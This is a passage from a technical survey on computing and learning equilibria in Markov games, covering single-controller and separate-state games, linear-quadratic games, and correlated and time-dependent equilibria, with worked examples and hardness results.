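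Daskalakis, Foster and Golowich's counterexample is a simple stopping game. In one version, player 1 either leaves, which ends the game after the current step, or stays, in which case the game ends with probability 1/2. There is no other discounting. Player 2 pays player 1 the following amounts.

| | Player 2 plays left | Player 2 plays right |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 stays | 1 | −0.1 |
| Player 1 leaves | 0.1 | 0 |

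Player 2 always prefers right, so in the only equilibrium player 1 leaves and player 2 plays right. If player 1 instead always stays and player 2 always plays left, the game lasts two steps on average and player 1 gets 2. At these policies, player 2's gradient predicts a gain of 2.2 from switching to right, and player 1's predicts a loss of 3.8 from leaving. The sum is −1.6, so the Minty condition fails.

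Player 1 would lose only 1.9, because its total would fall from 2 to 0.1. The gradient counts a loss of 1.9 at each of the two visits expected under the current policies, but if player 1 left, there would be only one visit. Halving player 1's gradient corrects this, and the total becomes $2.2-1.9=0.3$.

### Optimistic policy gradient with one controller

Anagnostides, Panageas and colleagues (2023), in *Optimistic Policy Gradient in Multi-Player Markov Games with a Single Controller*, build this correction into a more general condition. In each state, they multiply the controller's gradient by

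$$\frac{\text{visits under }x^*}{\text{visits under }x}.$$

The other players' gradients need no correction, because those players do not affect the visits. The weighted gradients then predict the exact gains from switching to $x_i^*$, so the condition becomes

$$\sum_iV_i(x_i^*,x_{-i})\ge\sum_iV_i(x)\quad\text{for every }x.$$

In a two-player zero-sum game, the right-hand side is zero. If $x^*$ is an equilibrium, player 1 guarantees the value of the game by using $x_1^*$, and player 2 guarantees minus that value by using $x_2^*$, so the left-hand side is at least zero.

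The learning algorithm takes optimistic gradient steps, like the earlier ones for zero-sum games, but on each player's overall value. The controller also divides its gradient in each state by the number of visits to that state under the current policies. The number of visits under $x^*$ is constant and appears only in the proof, so the controller does not need to know it. If several players controlled the transitions, the ratio would generally not split into one factor that depends on $x$ and another on $x^*$, and the method would not work.

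The proof bounds each player's regret for not having used a single fixed policy throughout. With optimistic steps, this bound gets smaller the more the policies move. The condition keeps the weighted sum of the regrets nonnegative, so the total squared movement must stay bounded. Some step is therefore short, and by gradient domination the policies at that step are nearly an equilibrium. Reaching a stationary ε-Nash equilibrium takes on the order of $1/\varepsilon^2$ iterations, times a factor polynomial in the size of the game, a mismatch coefficient and other parameters. The guarantee is for the best iterate, and it requires exact gradients and a μ that gives every state positive weight.

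The theorem needs only an average version of the condition: for every sequence $x^1,\dots,x^T$, there must be some $x^*$, which may depend on the sequence, such that

$$\sum_{t=1}^T\sum_iV_i(x_i^*,x_{-i}^t)\ge\sum_{t=1}^T\sum_iV_i(x^t).$$

Some such condition is necessary because single-controller games include all one-state games, in which finding a Nash equilibrium is PPAD-hard. In single-controller games with more states, even stationary CCEs are hard to compute.

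Some games with equilibrium collapse do not satisfy the average condition, contrary to a claim by Anagnostides and colleagues. Suppose a referee transfers either 3 from a shop owner to a rival or 1 from the rival to the owner, and keeps nothing. The owner controls the only transition by choosing whether to stay open or close after the current step, and closing ends all payments. With $\gamma=2/3$, staying open gives three discounted visits and closing gives one. This is a zero-sum polymatrix game with one controller, so equilibrium collapse holds.

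The average condition fails for the following sequence of two policy profiles. In the first, the referee fines the owner and the owner closes. In the second, the referee pays the owner and the owner stays open. The owner's discounted totals are −3 and 3, and all the players' values add up to zero. If the owner instead uses one fixed policy with $d$ discounted visits in both cases, it gets $-3d+d=-2d$, which is at most −2. The referee always gets zero and the rival has no choices, so neither can make up the difference.

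The proof wrongly treats the average value of several policy profiles as the value of a joint policy that redraws one of the profiles at every visit to a state. These values differ when the controller's policy changes how long play stays in a state. The convergence theorem therefore holds for single-controller games that satisfy the average condition, including two-player zero-sum games and stars whose centre controls the transitions. The proof does not extend it to all single-controller games with collapse.

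## Games with restricted transitions or linear dynamics

The algorithms for potential, team and network games depend mainly on how the players' rewards are related. Restricting how the state evolves can also make a game easier to solve. A player's value is normally a ratio of polynomials in its own policy, but under some restrictions it becomes linear in a different variable.

### Players with separate states

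In Etesami's model, every player has its own state, which only that player's actions affect:

$$P(s'\mid s,a)=\prod_i P_i(s_i'\mid s_i,a_i).$$

Each player's reward may depend on everyone's states and actions. For example, households with solar panels and batteries buy electricity at a price that rises with total demand, so a household's purchases affect what its neighbours pay, but not how much energy their batteries hold. Each player maximises its long-run average reward, using a stationary policy $\pi_i(a_i\mid s_i)$ that depends only on its own state.

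A player's occupancy measure $\rho_i(s_i,a_i)$ is the long-run share of time it spends in state $s_i$ taking action $a_i$. Suppose a household has a battery that is either full or empty. An empty battery recharges by the next day with probability 1/2, and the household uses up a full one with probability $p$ each day. In the long run, it uses the battery on a share $p/(1+2p)$ of days, which is not linear in $p$. But if we call this share $\rho$, the battery is empty on a share $2\rho$ of days and full but unused on the other $1-3\rho$. If each of these three situations has a fixed reward, the average reward is linear in $\rho$.

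In general, the possible measures are the nonnegative tables that add up to 1 and satisfy

$$\sum_{a_i}\rho_i(s_i',a_i)=\sum_{s_i,a_i}P_i(s_i'\mid s_i,a_i)\,\rho_i(s_i,a_i)\quad\text{for every }s_i',$$

so that a player enters each state as often as it leaves it. Dividing $\rho_i(s_i,a_i)$ by the total for state $s_i$ gives back the policy. Because the players' states evolve independently, the value is

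$$V_i(\rho)=\sum_{s,a}r_i(s,a)\prod_j\rho_j(s_j,a_j),$$

which is linear in $\rho_i$ when the other measures are fixed. The whole game thus becomes a one-shot game in which each player picks one point from a polytope.

The product formula relies on long-run averages. With discounting, the early steps keep their weight. If all batteries start full, they are likely to be full at the same time during those steps, so the joint share of time is no longer the product of the individual shares.

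An equilibrium of this game also rules out fewer profitable deviations than an equilibrium of an ordinary Markov game. For example, a household might infer from a high price today that its neighbours' batteries are empty, and use this information tomorrow. Under Etesami's definition, a household at equilibrium could still gain by switching to such a policy.

Independent states alone do not make the problem easy. If each player has only one state, the model is a one-shot game, so finding a Nash equilibrium is PPAD-hard unless the rewards have further structure.

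### Learning with separate states

Etesami's algorithm assumes that players know their own transition probabilities but see only their own states, actions and rewards. It works in episodes. In each episode, player $i$ does the following:

1. Convert the current measure $\rho_i$ into a policy and play it for $d$ steps, so that the starting state hardly matters any more.
2. Keep playing until every player has visited all of its own states. At the first visit to each state, divide the reward by the probability of the action taken, and record the result for that state and action.
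3. Multiply the recorded numbers by a step size and add them to a running total $Y_i$.
4. Choose the new measure that maximises $\sum\rho_iY_i-h_i(\rho_i)$, where $h_i$ is a strongly convex penalty such as half the squared length of $\rho_i$. Every entry of the measure must be at least a small constant $\delta_i$, so the player keeps exploring.

The division in step 2 corrects for actions that the player rarely takes, so the recorded numbers are on average almost equal to the gradient of $V_i$. Etesami assumes that, under every stationary policy, the influence of the starting state is multiplied by at most $e^{-1/\tau}$ at each step. The remaining bias is then at most $e^{-d/\tau}$. For the battery above, the influence at least halves every day, so waiting ten days reduces the bias to at most about 0.001.

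For arbitrary rewards, the algorithm has a polynomial bound on the players' total regret, which is how much more they would have earned per episode if each had used its best fixed policy throughout. Low regret does not imply an equilibrium. If two players in matching pennies cycle through the four combinations of heads and tails, neither has any regret, although at every step one of them could gain 1 by switching. Their average policies are an equilibrium, but averaging does not always produce one. Two drivers who take turns at the crossing also have no regret, but on average each chooses both actions with equal probability, which is not an equilibrium.

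Averaging does work if the game is socially concave, meaning that some positively weighted sum of the players' values is jointly concave in the measures and each player's value is convex in the other players' measures. Convexity limits the values players could get by deviating from the average measures, and concavity ensures that their values at those averages are not too low, so they can gain at most the average regret by deviating. The average measures therefore give an ε-Nash equilibrium after slightly more than order $1/\varepsilon^2$ episodes, times a factor polynomial in the number of players, the sizes of their state and action sets, and $1/\delta_i$.

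Two-player zero-sum games with separate states are socially concave. Zero-sum network games with separate states are also socially concave, because pairwise rewards make a player's value linear in the other players' measures. The hardness result for network games does not apply here, since its proof relies on players influencing one another's transitions.

Etesami simulated the electricity market with two households and with five, each with eight battery levels and eight possible levels of consumption. The households' average rewards stabilized within about 2,000 episodes, even though this game is not guaranteed to be socially concave. Stable average rewards do not show how much a household could still gain by deviating.

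### Unknown transition probabilities

*Scalable and Independent Learning of Nash Equilibrium Policies in n-Player Stochastic Games* (Qin and Etesami, 2023) drops the assumption that players know their own transition probabilities. Each player counts its transitions and keeps a confidence set of all transition probabilities consistent with the counts up to a margin of error. The margin shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt N$, where $N$ is the number of times the player has observed the given state and action.

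The player now uses a measure $q_i(s_i,a_i,s_i')$ that also records the next state. Each such measure determines a policy and an estimate of the transition probabilities, and the constraint that this estimate lie in the confidence set is linear in $q_i$. After each episode, the player updates the measure to increase the reward, with a penalty for large changes.

With high probability, the total regret falls below ε after on the order of $1/\varepsilon^2$ episodes. For two players with eight states and eight actions each, and ε = 0.1, the bound is about 100 million episodes, ignoring constants and logarithms. To limit the length of an episode, Qin and Etesami also assume that a player can move from any of its states to any other in one step. A battery that takes several days to charge violates this assumption.

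If the game has a globally stable equilibrium, the policies themselves converge to an ε-Nash equilibrium with high probability, but the result gives no convergence rate. Global stability is a strict form of the Minty condition. It requires the sum of the players' predicted gains from moving towards the equilibrium to be positive at every other point. Since values are linear in a player's own measure, an equilibrium can't be globally stable if a player is indifferent between two policies there, as in matching pennies.

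### Games with a single controller

Occupancy measures also simplify discounted games with two players in which only player 1 controls the transitions. Let $x(s,a)$ be the discounted share of time that player 1 spends in state $s$ taking action $a$, and let $y(b\mid s)$ be player 2's policy. As Farina and colleagues note, player 2 cannot affect $x$, so

$$V_i=\sum_{s,a,b}x(s,a)\,y(b\mid s)\,r_i(s,a,b)$$

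is linear in $x$ for fixed $y$ and linear in $y$ for fixed $x$.

For example, suppose a burglar again chooses between a bank worth 1 and a shop worth 1/2, but now leaves town for good after trying the bank, whether or not the guard is watching it. The burglar gets nothing on a night when the guard watches the right building, and the guard gets 1. Let $\gamma=0.8$, and let $x_B$ and $x_S$ be the discounted shares of time that the burglar spends on each building. The burglar is in town on the first night and after every attempt on the shop, so

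$$x_B+x_S=0.2+0.8\,x_S.$$

The guard is willing to watch either building only if $x_B=x_S$. Both shares are therefore 1/6, and the burglar chooses each building half the time. If the guard watches the bank with probability $q$, the burglar gets $q/2$ by always choosing the shop and $0.2(1-q)$ by choosing the bank at once. These are equal at $q=2/7$. The solution is rational because all the equations are linear, whereas the value contained $\sqrt{201}$ in the earlier burglar game, where both players influenced whether the burglar went to prison.

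### Complementarity and pivoting

In the example, we knew that both players would use both actions. In general, we must also find out which actions the players use. Besides the linear constraints that make $x$ an occupancy measure and $y$ a policy, an equilibrium satisfies

$$x(s,a)\ge0,\qquad v(s)\ge(1-\gamma)\sum_b y(b\mid s)\,r_1(s,a,b)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,v(s'),$$

$$y(b\mid s)\ge0,\qquad w(s)\ge\sum_a x(s,a)\,r_2(s,a,b).$$

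For every state and action, at least one of the two inequalities on each line must hold with equality, so a player uses an action only if it is optimal. Finding numbers that satisfy linear constraints paired in this way is a linear complementarity problem.

Pivoting methods such as Lemke's algorithm solve such problems by moving along the edges of a polyhedron from corner to corner. At each step, one variable becomes positive and another becomes zero. The method must stop because a polyhedron has finitely many corners and, with a standard rule for breaking ties, the path never visits a corner twice. Each corner solves a system of linear equations, so if the game's data are rational, the corners are too. Pivoting therefore cannot find an exact equilibrium of a game whose equilibria are all irrational, so researchers looked for classes of games with rational equilibria.

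A game has the orderfield property if its values and some equilibrium policies lie in the same number system as its data, for example the rational numbers. In *An orderfield property for stochastic games when one player controls transition probabilities*, Parthasarathy and Raghavan (1981) showed that two-player games with a single controller have this property. If the game is also zero-sum, linear programming solves it in polynomial time.

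Nowak and Raghavan showed in 1993 that one can also solve the general-sum case through a one-shot game in which each player picks a deterministic stationary plan. This works because, with a single controller, drawing the controller's plan at random before play starts gives the same occupancy measure as some stationary policy, and averaging the other player's plans state by state does not change either player's value. In most Markov games, such a random draw is not equivalent to any stationary policy. But with 20 states and two actions per state, each player has about a million plans, while the complementarity problem needs only a few variables per state.

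Even so, pivoting may take exponentially many steps, because the number of corners can grow exponentially with the number of variables. In 2004, Savani and von Stengel constructed two-player one-shot games on which the closely related Lemke–Howson algorithm takes exponentially many steps. Single-controller games include all one-shot games, so solving them is PPAD-hard. Farina and colleagues' hardness result for correlated policies implies that finding a perfect stationary ε-Nash equilibrium is hard even with two actions per player in each state and a constant ε.

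The problem is easy if the controller does not affect the rewards. The other player then picks its best action in each state, and the controller solves an ordinary Markov decision process. Optimistic policy gradient also works for some single-controller games with more than two players, under the extra condition described earlier.

### Additive games and other rational classes

Raghavan, Tijs and Vrieze, in *On Stochastic Games with Additive Reward and Transition Structure*, study two-player games in which rewards and transition probabilities are sums of a part that depends on player 1's action and a part that depends on player 2's. In the zero-sum case, the entries of each stage game have the form $f(a)+g(b)$, so player 1 should maximise $f$ whatever player 2 does, and player 2 should minimise $g$. Both players therefore have optimal deterministic stationary policies, and the paper gives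 finite algorithms for finding them.

This does not extend to general-sum games. Turn-based games are additive because only one player's action matters in each state, and one of them, the token game, has no deterministic stationary equilibrium. The PPAD-hardness of turn-based games also carries over to additive games.

The fishery is additive too, since a boat's reward depends only on its own action and each boat that fishes hard adds 1/2 to the probability of collapse. If a boat expects a value of $v$ from a healthy stock, fishing hard gains 0.1 now and loses $0.4v$ later, so fishing hard is better when $v$ is below 1/4, whatever the other boat does now. The game still has three equilibria because $v$ depends on what both boats do later.

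*Ordered field property for stochastic games* (1981) proves that zero-sum games also have rational solutions if control of the transitions switches between players from state to state. *A class of stochastic games with ordered field property* (Vrieze, Tijs and colleagues, 1990) covers two-player, two-state general-sum games in which one player controls the rewards. *Orderfield property of mixtures of stochastic games* (Krishnamurthy, Parthasarathy and Ravindran, 2010) gives conditions under which a game that combines states from different classes keeps the ordered field property. Hansen and Nie's proof of PPAD membership implies the property for two-player turn-based general-sum games.

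### Linear-quadratic games

In a linear-quadratic game, the state $z$ and the players' actions $u_i$ are vectors of real numbers, so a policy can no longer be a table. The state changes according to

$$z_{t+1}=Az_t+\sum_iB_iu_{i,t},$$

and player $i$ minimises the expected sum of $z_t^\top Q_iz_t+u_{i,t}^\top R_iu_{i,t}$ over all steps. A typical stationary policy is $u_i=-K_iz$, where the matrix $K_i$, called the gain, is what the player learns. Fink's existence theorem does not cover these games, but equilibria in linear policies exist under suitable assumptions.

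*Policy-Gradient Algorithms Have No Guarantees of Convergence in Linear Quadratic Games* (Mazumdar, Ratliff and colleagues, 2019) studies players who simultaneously update their feedback gains by gradient steps, with an infinite horizon and no noise. If the other players' gains are fixed, a player faces a standard control problem in which the gradient vanishes only at the optimum. So if the starting state varies in every direction, gradient play can stop only at a Nash equilibrium.

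Gradient play may still never reach a Nash equilibrium. Near an equilibrium, a step of size $\eta$ multiplies the error in certain directions by about $1-\eta\lambda$, where each $\lambda$ is an eigenvalue of the matrix of gradient derivatives. In one of Mazumdar and colleagues' games, with a two-dimensional state and one control per player, the eigenvalues are 10.88, 2.02, −0.21 and −0.06. With $\eta=0.05$, the error in the direction with eigenvalue −0.21 grows by about 1 per cent per step. Smaller steps slow this growth but do not prevent it. Players who start at random near such an equilibrium avoid it with probability 1.

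To find out how common this is, Mazumdar and colleagues drew 1,000 random matrices $A$ for each of many settings of the other parameters. Depending on the setting, 0 to 25 per cent of the games had an equilibrium that gradient play avoids. In the two games they simulated in detail, play moved away from the equilibrium and settled into a cycle, and the average gains also differed from the equilibrium.

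Other methods can still find these equilibria. Mazumdar and colleagues computed the equilibria of their games by iterating on the equations that characterise an equilibrium. The method in *A Policy Iteration Algorithm for N-player General-Sum Linear Quadratic Dynamic Games* (2024) converged in all of the paper's experiments, in less time than policy gradient. In zero-sum games, gradient methods do have a global convergence guarantee. Zhang, Yang and Başar (2019) proved this in *Policy Optimization Provably Converges to Nash Equilibria in Zero-Sum Linear Quadratic Games* for nested updates, in which one player optimises its policy between the other's steps.

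### Finite horizons and noise

Hambly, Xu and Yang (2023), in *Policy Gradient Methods Find the Nash Equilibrium...*, prove global convergence for general-sum games with any number of players, but the games have a fixed number of steps, and Gaussian noise disturbs the state at each one. Players use a separate gain for every step, so their policies are not stationary. They also assume that the equations for a linear equilibrium have a unique solution and that the noise exceeds a bound that depends on the game's parameters. Under these assumptions, the error shrinks geometrically.

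Hambly and colleagues' main method, natural policy gradient, divides each player's gradient by the covariance matrix of the state. It converged on a finite-horizon version of Mazumdar and colleagues' experiment, given suitable starting policies and step sizes. Hambly and colleagues suggest that noise smooths the cost function and helps players escape cycles. But with exact gradients, the amount of noise does not change the natural gradient updates, because noise affects a player's gradient only through the covariance matrix, which the division cancels.

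Some games do not converge at any noise level. Suppose two players see a state with two coordinates and act once. Player 1 adds $u_1$ to the first coordinate, player 2 adds $u_2$ to the second, and noise with mean zero then shifts both. If the result is $(y,z)$, the players' costs are

$$(y+2z)^2+z^2+\tfrac12u_1^2\qquad\text{and}\qquad(2y+z)^2+y^2+\tfrac12u_2^2.$$

The game has exactly one equilibrium in linear policies, but each natural gradient step multiplies the error in $K_1-K_2$ by $1+\eta$, so from almost every starting point, play moves away from the equilibrium. The noise only adds a constant to each player's expected cost, so the noise condition in Hambly and colleagues' theorem cannot hold in this game, however large the noise is.

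## What can be learned with correlated or time-dependent policies

The open problem is to learn policies that are stationary and under which the players randomise independently. Dropping only one of these requirements does not make the problem tractable, because stationary correlated equilibria and time-dependent Nash equilibria are both PPAD-hard to compute. If both are dropped, efficient algorithms exist, even when the players do not know the game at the start.

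### Correlation in turn-based games

In a one-state game, correlation makes the problem easy. Let $\sigma(a)$ be the probability that the signal recommends the joint action $a$. Then $\sigma$ is a coarse correlated equilibrium (CCE) if, for every player $i$ and action $b$,

$$\sum_a\sigma(a)\,\big[u_i(a)-u_i(b,a_{-i})\big]\ge0.$$

These inequalities are linear in $\sigma$, so linear programming finds a solution in time polynomial in the size of the payoff table. A Nash equilibrium must also be a product of independent probabilities, which is not a linear condition.

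With several states, the payoffs $u_i$ become action values, which depend on the policy itself, so the inequalities are no longer linear in the policy. In turn-based games, correlation does not help, as Daskalakis and colleagues point out. Only one player's action matters in each state, so it makes no difference whether the other players' actions there depend on it. We can therefore replace a stationary joint policy with independent policies that have the same marginals, without changing any player's value or the value of any deviation. A stationary ε-CCE thus gives a stationary ε-Nash equilibrium, and all the hardness results for turn-based games apply to both. In the token game, for example, the players send with probabilities 2/3 and 5/12 even if they share a signal.

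### Correlation with a single controller

This argument left open whether stationary CCEs are hard to compute only because they coincide with Nash equilibria in the games used for the proof. In July 2026, Farina and colleagues showed that finding a stationary ε-CCE is PPAD-complete in two-player games where one player controls all the transitions. CCEs in these games can involve real correlation, so the hardness does not depend on their coinciding with Nash equilibria.

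The proof again turns a Pure-Circuit instance into a game with one state per node. The turn-based proof relied on two players who alternated, so that one player's action in a state rewarded the other. With a single controller, Farina and colleagues need a different way to pass values from gate to gate. In every state, both players choose 0 or 1, and their rewards are as follows:

- The second player, whom we will call the copier, gets 1 if its action matches the controller's.
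- The controller gets 1 if the copier chooses 1.

Let $q_u$ be the probability that the controller chooses 1 in state $u$, and $p_u$ the probability that the copier does. We read the node's value as 0 if $p_u\le1/4$, 1 if $p_u\ge3/4$, and undecided otherwise. The discount factor is 1/16, so state $u$ is worth between $\tfrac{15}{16}p_u$ and $\tfrac{15}{16}p_u+\tfrac1{16}$ to the controller.

The **controller-forcing gadget** makes the controller compute each gate's output. For a NOT gate with input $u$ and output $v$, the controller's action 0 in state $v$ leads to $u$, and action 1 leads to an absorbing state worth 1/2. If $u$ reads 0, it is worth at most $19/64\approx0.30$, so action 1 leads to a better state. The controller's immediate reward depends only on the copier's action, so the controller has no reason to choose 0, and it loses nothing now by ignoring the signal. In general, suppose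 one action leads to a state worth at least 1/256 more than the other. If the controller chose the worse action with probability above 1/16, it could gain more than

$$\tfrac1{16}\cdot\tfrac1{256}\cdot\tfrac1{16}=\tfrac1{65{,}536}$$

by switching. In a perfect ε-CCE with ε below this number, $q_v$ is therefore at least 15/16 or at most 1/16.

The **copy gadget** passes the controller's choice on to the copier. Suppose $q_v\ge15/16$ but $p_v\le3/4$. The controller then chooses 1 while the copier chooses 0 with probability at least 3/16, and both choose 0 with probability at most 1/16. By always choosing 1 in this state, the copier would match at least 1/8 more often. It would also give up the signal, and so might match less often later, but later steps have a total weight of only 1/16. The net gain is at least

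$$\tfrac{15}{16}\cdot\tfrac18-\tfrac1{16}=\tfrac7{128}\approx0.055,$$

which is far more than ε. So $p_v$ must exceed 3/4, and $v$ reads 1, as the NOT gate requires. The other gates differ only in where the controller's actions lead.

The gadgets do not remove the correlation. In an example by Farina and colleagues, both players in one state receive a shared signal to choose 0 with probability 4/5 and 1 with probability 1/5, so the copier always matches the other player. If they chose independently with the same probabilities, the copier would match only 68 per cent of the time and could raise this to 80 per cent by always choosing 0. The CCE still gives a solution to the circuit, although its marginals are not a Nash equilibrium.

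The hardness holds for every fixed discount factor $\gamma \in [1/16, 1)$, not only small ones, because one can slow a game down without changing its values. For $\gamma=0.9$, it is enough to let the state change with probability 1/135 per step and otherwise stay the same, whatever the players do.

If the equilibrium condition holds only on average over μ, the copy gadget must be changed. A copier who deviates gains in states where copying fails but may lose in states where the signal lets it match more often than any fixed action would, and these gains and losses could cancel. Farina and colleagues therefore give the controller a small reward for a mismatch. If the signal helps the copier match, the controller can now gain by drawing its own action independently, so in either case one of the players gains by deviating. With this change, they prove that the problem is hard for some constant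 ε if the PCP-for-PPAD conjecture holds. Their theorem is conditional because it predates OpenAI's proof of the conjecture, described earlier. A separate argument proves hardness without the conjecture for errors below a constant divided by $|S|^2$.

Farina and colleagues also describe equilibrium collapse as the exact boundary between easy and hard single-controller games. Their description relies on the claim by Anagnostides and colleagues that optimistic policy gradient works whenever collapse holds. That claim's proof has the gap described earlier, so the boundary is not yet established.

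### Drawing the policies once

The problem becomes easy in single-controller games if the players can use a shared random seed to choose a whole profile of stationary policies before play begins. As explained earlier, each player's value is linear in its own choice when the controller's policy is described by its occupancy measure. Standard learning rules therefore guarantee every player low regret, and drawing a profile at random from those they used gives an approximate CCE.

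One cannot simply turn the result into a stationary joint policy. Take the burglar who leaves town after trying the bank, with $\gamma=0.8$, and suppose that he has bribed the guard, who now gets 0 whatever happens. A seed picks one of two profiles:

- With probability 3/4, the burglar always tries the shop and the guard always watches the bank.
- With probability 1/4, the burglar tries the bank at once and the guard watches the shop.

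The burglar gets $\tfrac34\cdot\tfrac12+\tfrac14\cdot0.2=0.425$ by following the seed. If he ignores it, he gets $\tfrac34\cdot\tfrac12=0.375$ by always trying the shop and 0.05 by trying the bank at once. Following the seed is therefore a CCE.

Suppose a device instead redraws one of the two recommendations every night with the same odds. The burglar then soon has to leave town and his value falls to 0.3125, so he would do better to ignore the device and always try the shop, which still gives 0.375. Redrawing with odds of 15 to 1 would restore his value to 0.425, but the guard would then watch the bank so often that always trying the shop would give 0.469. Other stationary CCEs exist in this game, but the hardness result implies that no efficient conversion works in every single-controller game unless PPAD has polynomial-time algorithms.

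### Backward induction

If the policy may depend on the step number, computing a CCE of a known game is straightforward. Cut play off after $H=\lceil\ln(1/\varepsilon)/(1-\gamma)\rceil$ steps, set all values after step $H$ to zero, and work backwards. At step $h$, solve the stage game in each state $s$ with the payoffs

$$(1-\gamma)\,r_i(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,V_{i,h+1}(s').$$

Linear programming finds a CCE of this stage game. This CCE becomes the policy for state $s$ at step $h$, and $V_{i,h}(s)$ is player $i$'s payoff in it.

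Backward induction shows that the result is an equilibrium. Suppose no player can gain by deviating after step $h$. A player who deviates at step $h$ then gets at most $V_{i,h+1}$ from the next state, so its total is at most what it could earn in the stage game with an independent action. Because the stored policy is a CCE, that is at most $V_{i,h}(s)$. Repeating the argument back to the first step shows that no player can gain by deviating within the $H$ steps, and later steps add at most ε.

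The computation is a form of value iteration, but it works even on games where value iteration cycles, because the estimates don't have to converge. The values at step $h+1$ are already fixed when the algorithm computes those at step $h$. A stationary policy has to be the same at both steps, so the values depend on themselves.

### Learning an unknown game with SPoCMAR

Players who don't know the game must also discover how to reach its states. The first algorithms that learned time-dependent CCEs needed a number of samples exponential in the number of players. Daskalakis and colleagues avoid this with SPoCMAR (Stage-based Policy Cover for Multi-Agent Learning with Rmax).

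Each player runs a bandit algorithm in every state. The algorithm learns only from the rewards of the actions it takes, and over many rounds it does almost as well as the best single action would have done. SPoCMAR also keeps a list, initially empty, of familiar step-state pairs, each with a saved policy that reaches it. The players then repeat the following stage, summing rewards over $H$ steps without discounting.

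1. Start with the last step, $h=H$, and give every player a new bandit algorithm in each state.
2. Play $K$ episodes with each saved policy that reaches a familiar state at step $h$, and $K$ more with uniformly random actions. At step $h$ itself, let the bandit algorithms choose.
3. Give each player's bandit algorithm its feedback. In a familiar state, this is the player's reward plus its estimated value at the next state. In an unfamiliar state, it is the highest total that the remaining steps could possibly pay.
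4. For each state, define the policy at step $h$ as a random draw from the joint actions that the players took there during this stage. Each player's value estimate is its average feedback.
5. Move back one step and repeat, until $h=1$.
6. Play the complete policy many times and count the visits. If it often reaches unfamiliar pairs, add them to the list, save the policy with them, and start a new stage. Otherwise, stop and output the policy.

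In each stage game, the bandit algorithms guarantee that no single action would have earned a player much more against the others' actual choices. A player therefore gains little by ignoring a joint action drawn at random from those played and choosing a fixed action instead, so step 4 gives an approximate CCE.

The inflated values in step 3 lead the players to explore. They also protect the final policy against deviations into unfamiliar states, since a deviating player cannot get more there than the inflated values. When the algorithm stops, its policy rarely visits such states, so its value estimates are nearly correct. It stops after at most $H|S|+1$ stages because every stage but the last adds a pair to the list.

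For discounted games, the number of trajectories is of order

$$\frac{|S|^3\max_i|A_i|}{(1-\gamma)^{10}\,\varepsilon^3},$$

up to logarithmic factors. With 10 states, 5 actions per player, $\gamma=0.9$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$, this is about $5\times10^{16}$ before constants, so the bound is mainly of theoretical interest. But it depends on the number of actions of a single player, not on the number of joint actions. Cui, Zhang and Du later reduced the dependence on ε to $1/\varepsilon^2$.

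### Shared randomness and V-learning

The players can run SPoCMAR without communicating if they all see the same random bits. Each player remembers the action it took on each visit to a state. To replay a correlated policy, the players use the shared bits to pick a visit, say the 37th, and each repeats what it did then. If each player picked a visit independently, the correlation would disappear, and two drivers who had learned to go one at a time would average 7/16 instead of 3/4.

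SPoCMAR needs shared bits during training as well as afterwards, because step 2 replays earlier correlated policies. V-learning, which Chi Jin and three colleagues introduced in 2021, needs them only to follow the final policy. Like SPoCMAR, it runs a bandit algorithm for each player in every state and uses a polynomial number of samples, but its output is not a Markov policy.

V-learning trains all the steps together, so the feedback at one step reflects later policies that were still changing. To obtain the values it learned, the players have to reproduce those policies in the right combination. They draw a common training episode at random, and as play continues, they draw earlier episodes whose policies they use next. Each draw limits the next, so what the players do in a state depends on how they got there. SPoCMAR avoids this by fixing the policies for later steps before it trains the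 earlier ones, but it has to restart its bandit algorithms in every stage.

### Time-dependent Nash equilibria

Backward induction could also use a Nash equilibrium of each stage game, but finding one is PPAD-hard. No other method avoids this hardness, because it holds even for games with one state.

Suppose $m$ players in a one-state game follow independent policies that depend only on the step number. Nobody reacts to a deviation, so a player's total gain from deviating is a weighted average of its possible gains at each step. In an ε-Nash equilibrium, each player's average is at most ε, so the averages sum to at most $m\varepsilon$. This means there is some step at which no player can gain more than $m\varepsilon$. The policies are specified separately for only $H$ steps, so we can find an $m\varepsilon$-Nash equilibrium of the one-shot game by checking each step.

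An efficient algorithm for time-dependent Nash equilibria would thus solve one-shot games efficiently. As *Pure-Circuit* (2022) recounts, known hardness results rule this out unless PPAD problems have polynomial-time algorithms.

Policies that depend on history can create new equilibria, as in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, but they do not remove the worst-case hardness. A one-shot game becomes an infinite-horizon Markov game if play moves permanently after the first step to a second state where all rewards are zero. Only the first actions matter, and the players choose them with no history. In every Nash equilibrium of this Markov game, whatever kind of policy it uses, the first-step strategies therefore form a Nash equilibrium of the one-shot game.

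### Independent learners

SPoCMAR and V-learning coordinate the players through shared random bits. *Independent Reinforcement Learning in Discounted Markov Games*, by Yorulmaz, Aydın and Başar, studies what players can achieve if they share nothing during training. In each episode, every player follows its own time-dependent Markov policy. The output is the list of policy profiles they used, and after training a shared seed picks one of them for the whole game. The aim is a CCE against deviations that may depend on the full history of play.

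In a one-shot game, any learning rules with low regret would be enough. In a Markov game, the players' changes at early steps alter how often play reaches each later state, so the states that matter most for a player's regret keep shifting. Yorulmaz and colleagues handle this by making players learn more slowly at earlier steps. With $H$ steps and $T$ episodes, the learning rate at step $h$ is proportional to

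$$T^{-\frac{3(H-h)+1}{3H+1}}.$$

For $H=2$ and 10 million episodes, the two factors are 0.0001 and 0.1, so the later step can adapt while the earlier one barely changes. Apart from this schedule, the method is related to the optimistic gradient steps used in zero-sum games.

The error after $T$ episodes is of order $T^{-3/(3H+1)}$, so it shrinks much more slowly when $H$ is large. Halving it takes about 5 times as many episodes when $H=2$ and nearly 1,300 times as many when $H=10$. With discounting, an error of ε requires an $H$ of only about $\ln(1/\varepsilon)/(1-\gamma)$. For a fixed γ, the number of episodes is therefore $(1/\varepsilon)^{O(\log(1/\varepsilon))}$, which is quasi-polynomial. The exponent also grows with $1/(1-\gamma)$, so the method does not meet the open problem's standard of efficiency. Even for two players with two actions each and $\gamma=1/2$, the bound exceeds $10^{60}$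 episodes for an error of 0.01 in values not scaled by $1-\gamma$.

This version assumes that players see the exact value of each of their actions after every episode. If they see only the states and their own actions and costs, they can hold their policies fixed for a block of episodes to estimate the values. The guarantee then also requires that, whenever the players explore a little, play reaches every state at every step with at least some minimum probability. In simulations of four small games, the error fell steadily with both kinds of feedback.

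Assuming the Exponential Time Hypothesis for PPAD, Yorulmaz and colleagues also prove a lower bound. For every fixed discount factor and every polynomial limit on the length of the list, there is a polynomially small error that no polynomial-time algorithm can achieve in all games, even if the algorithm is centralized and knows the game.

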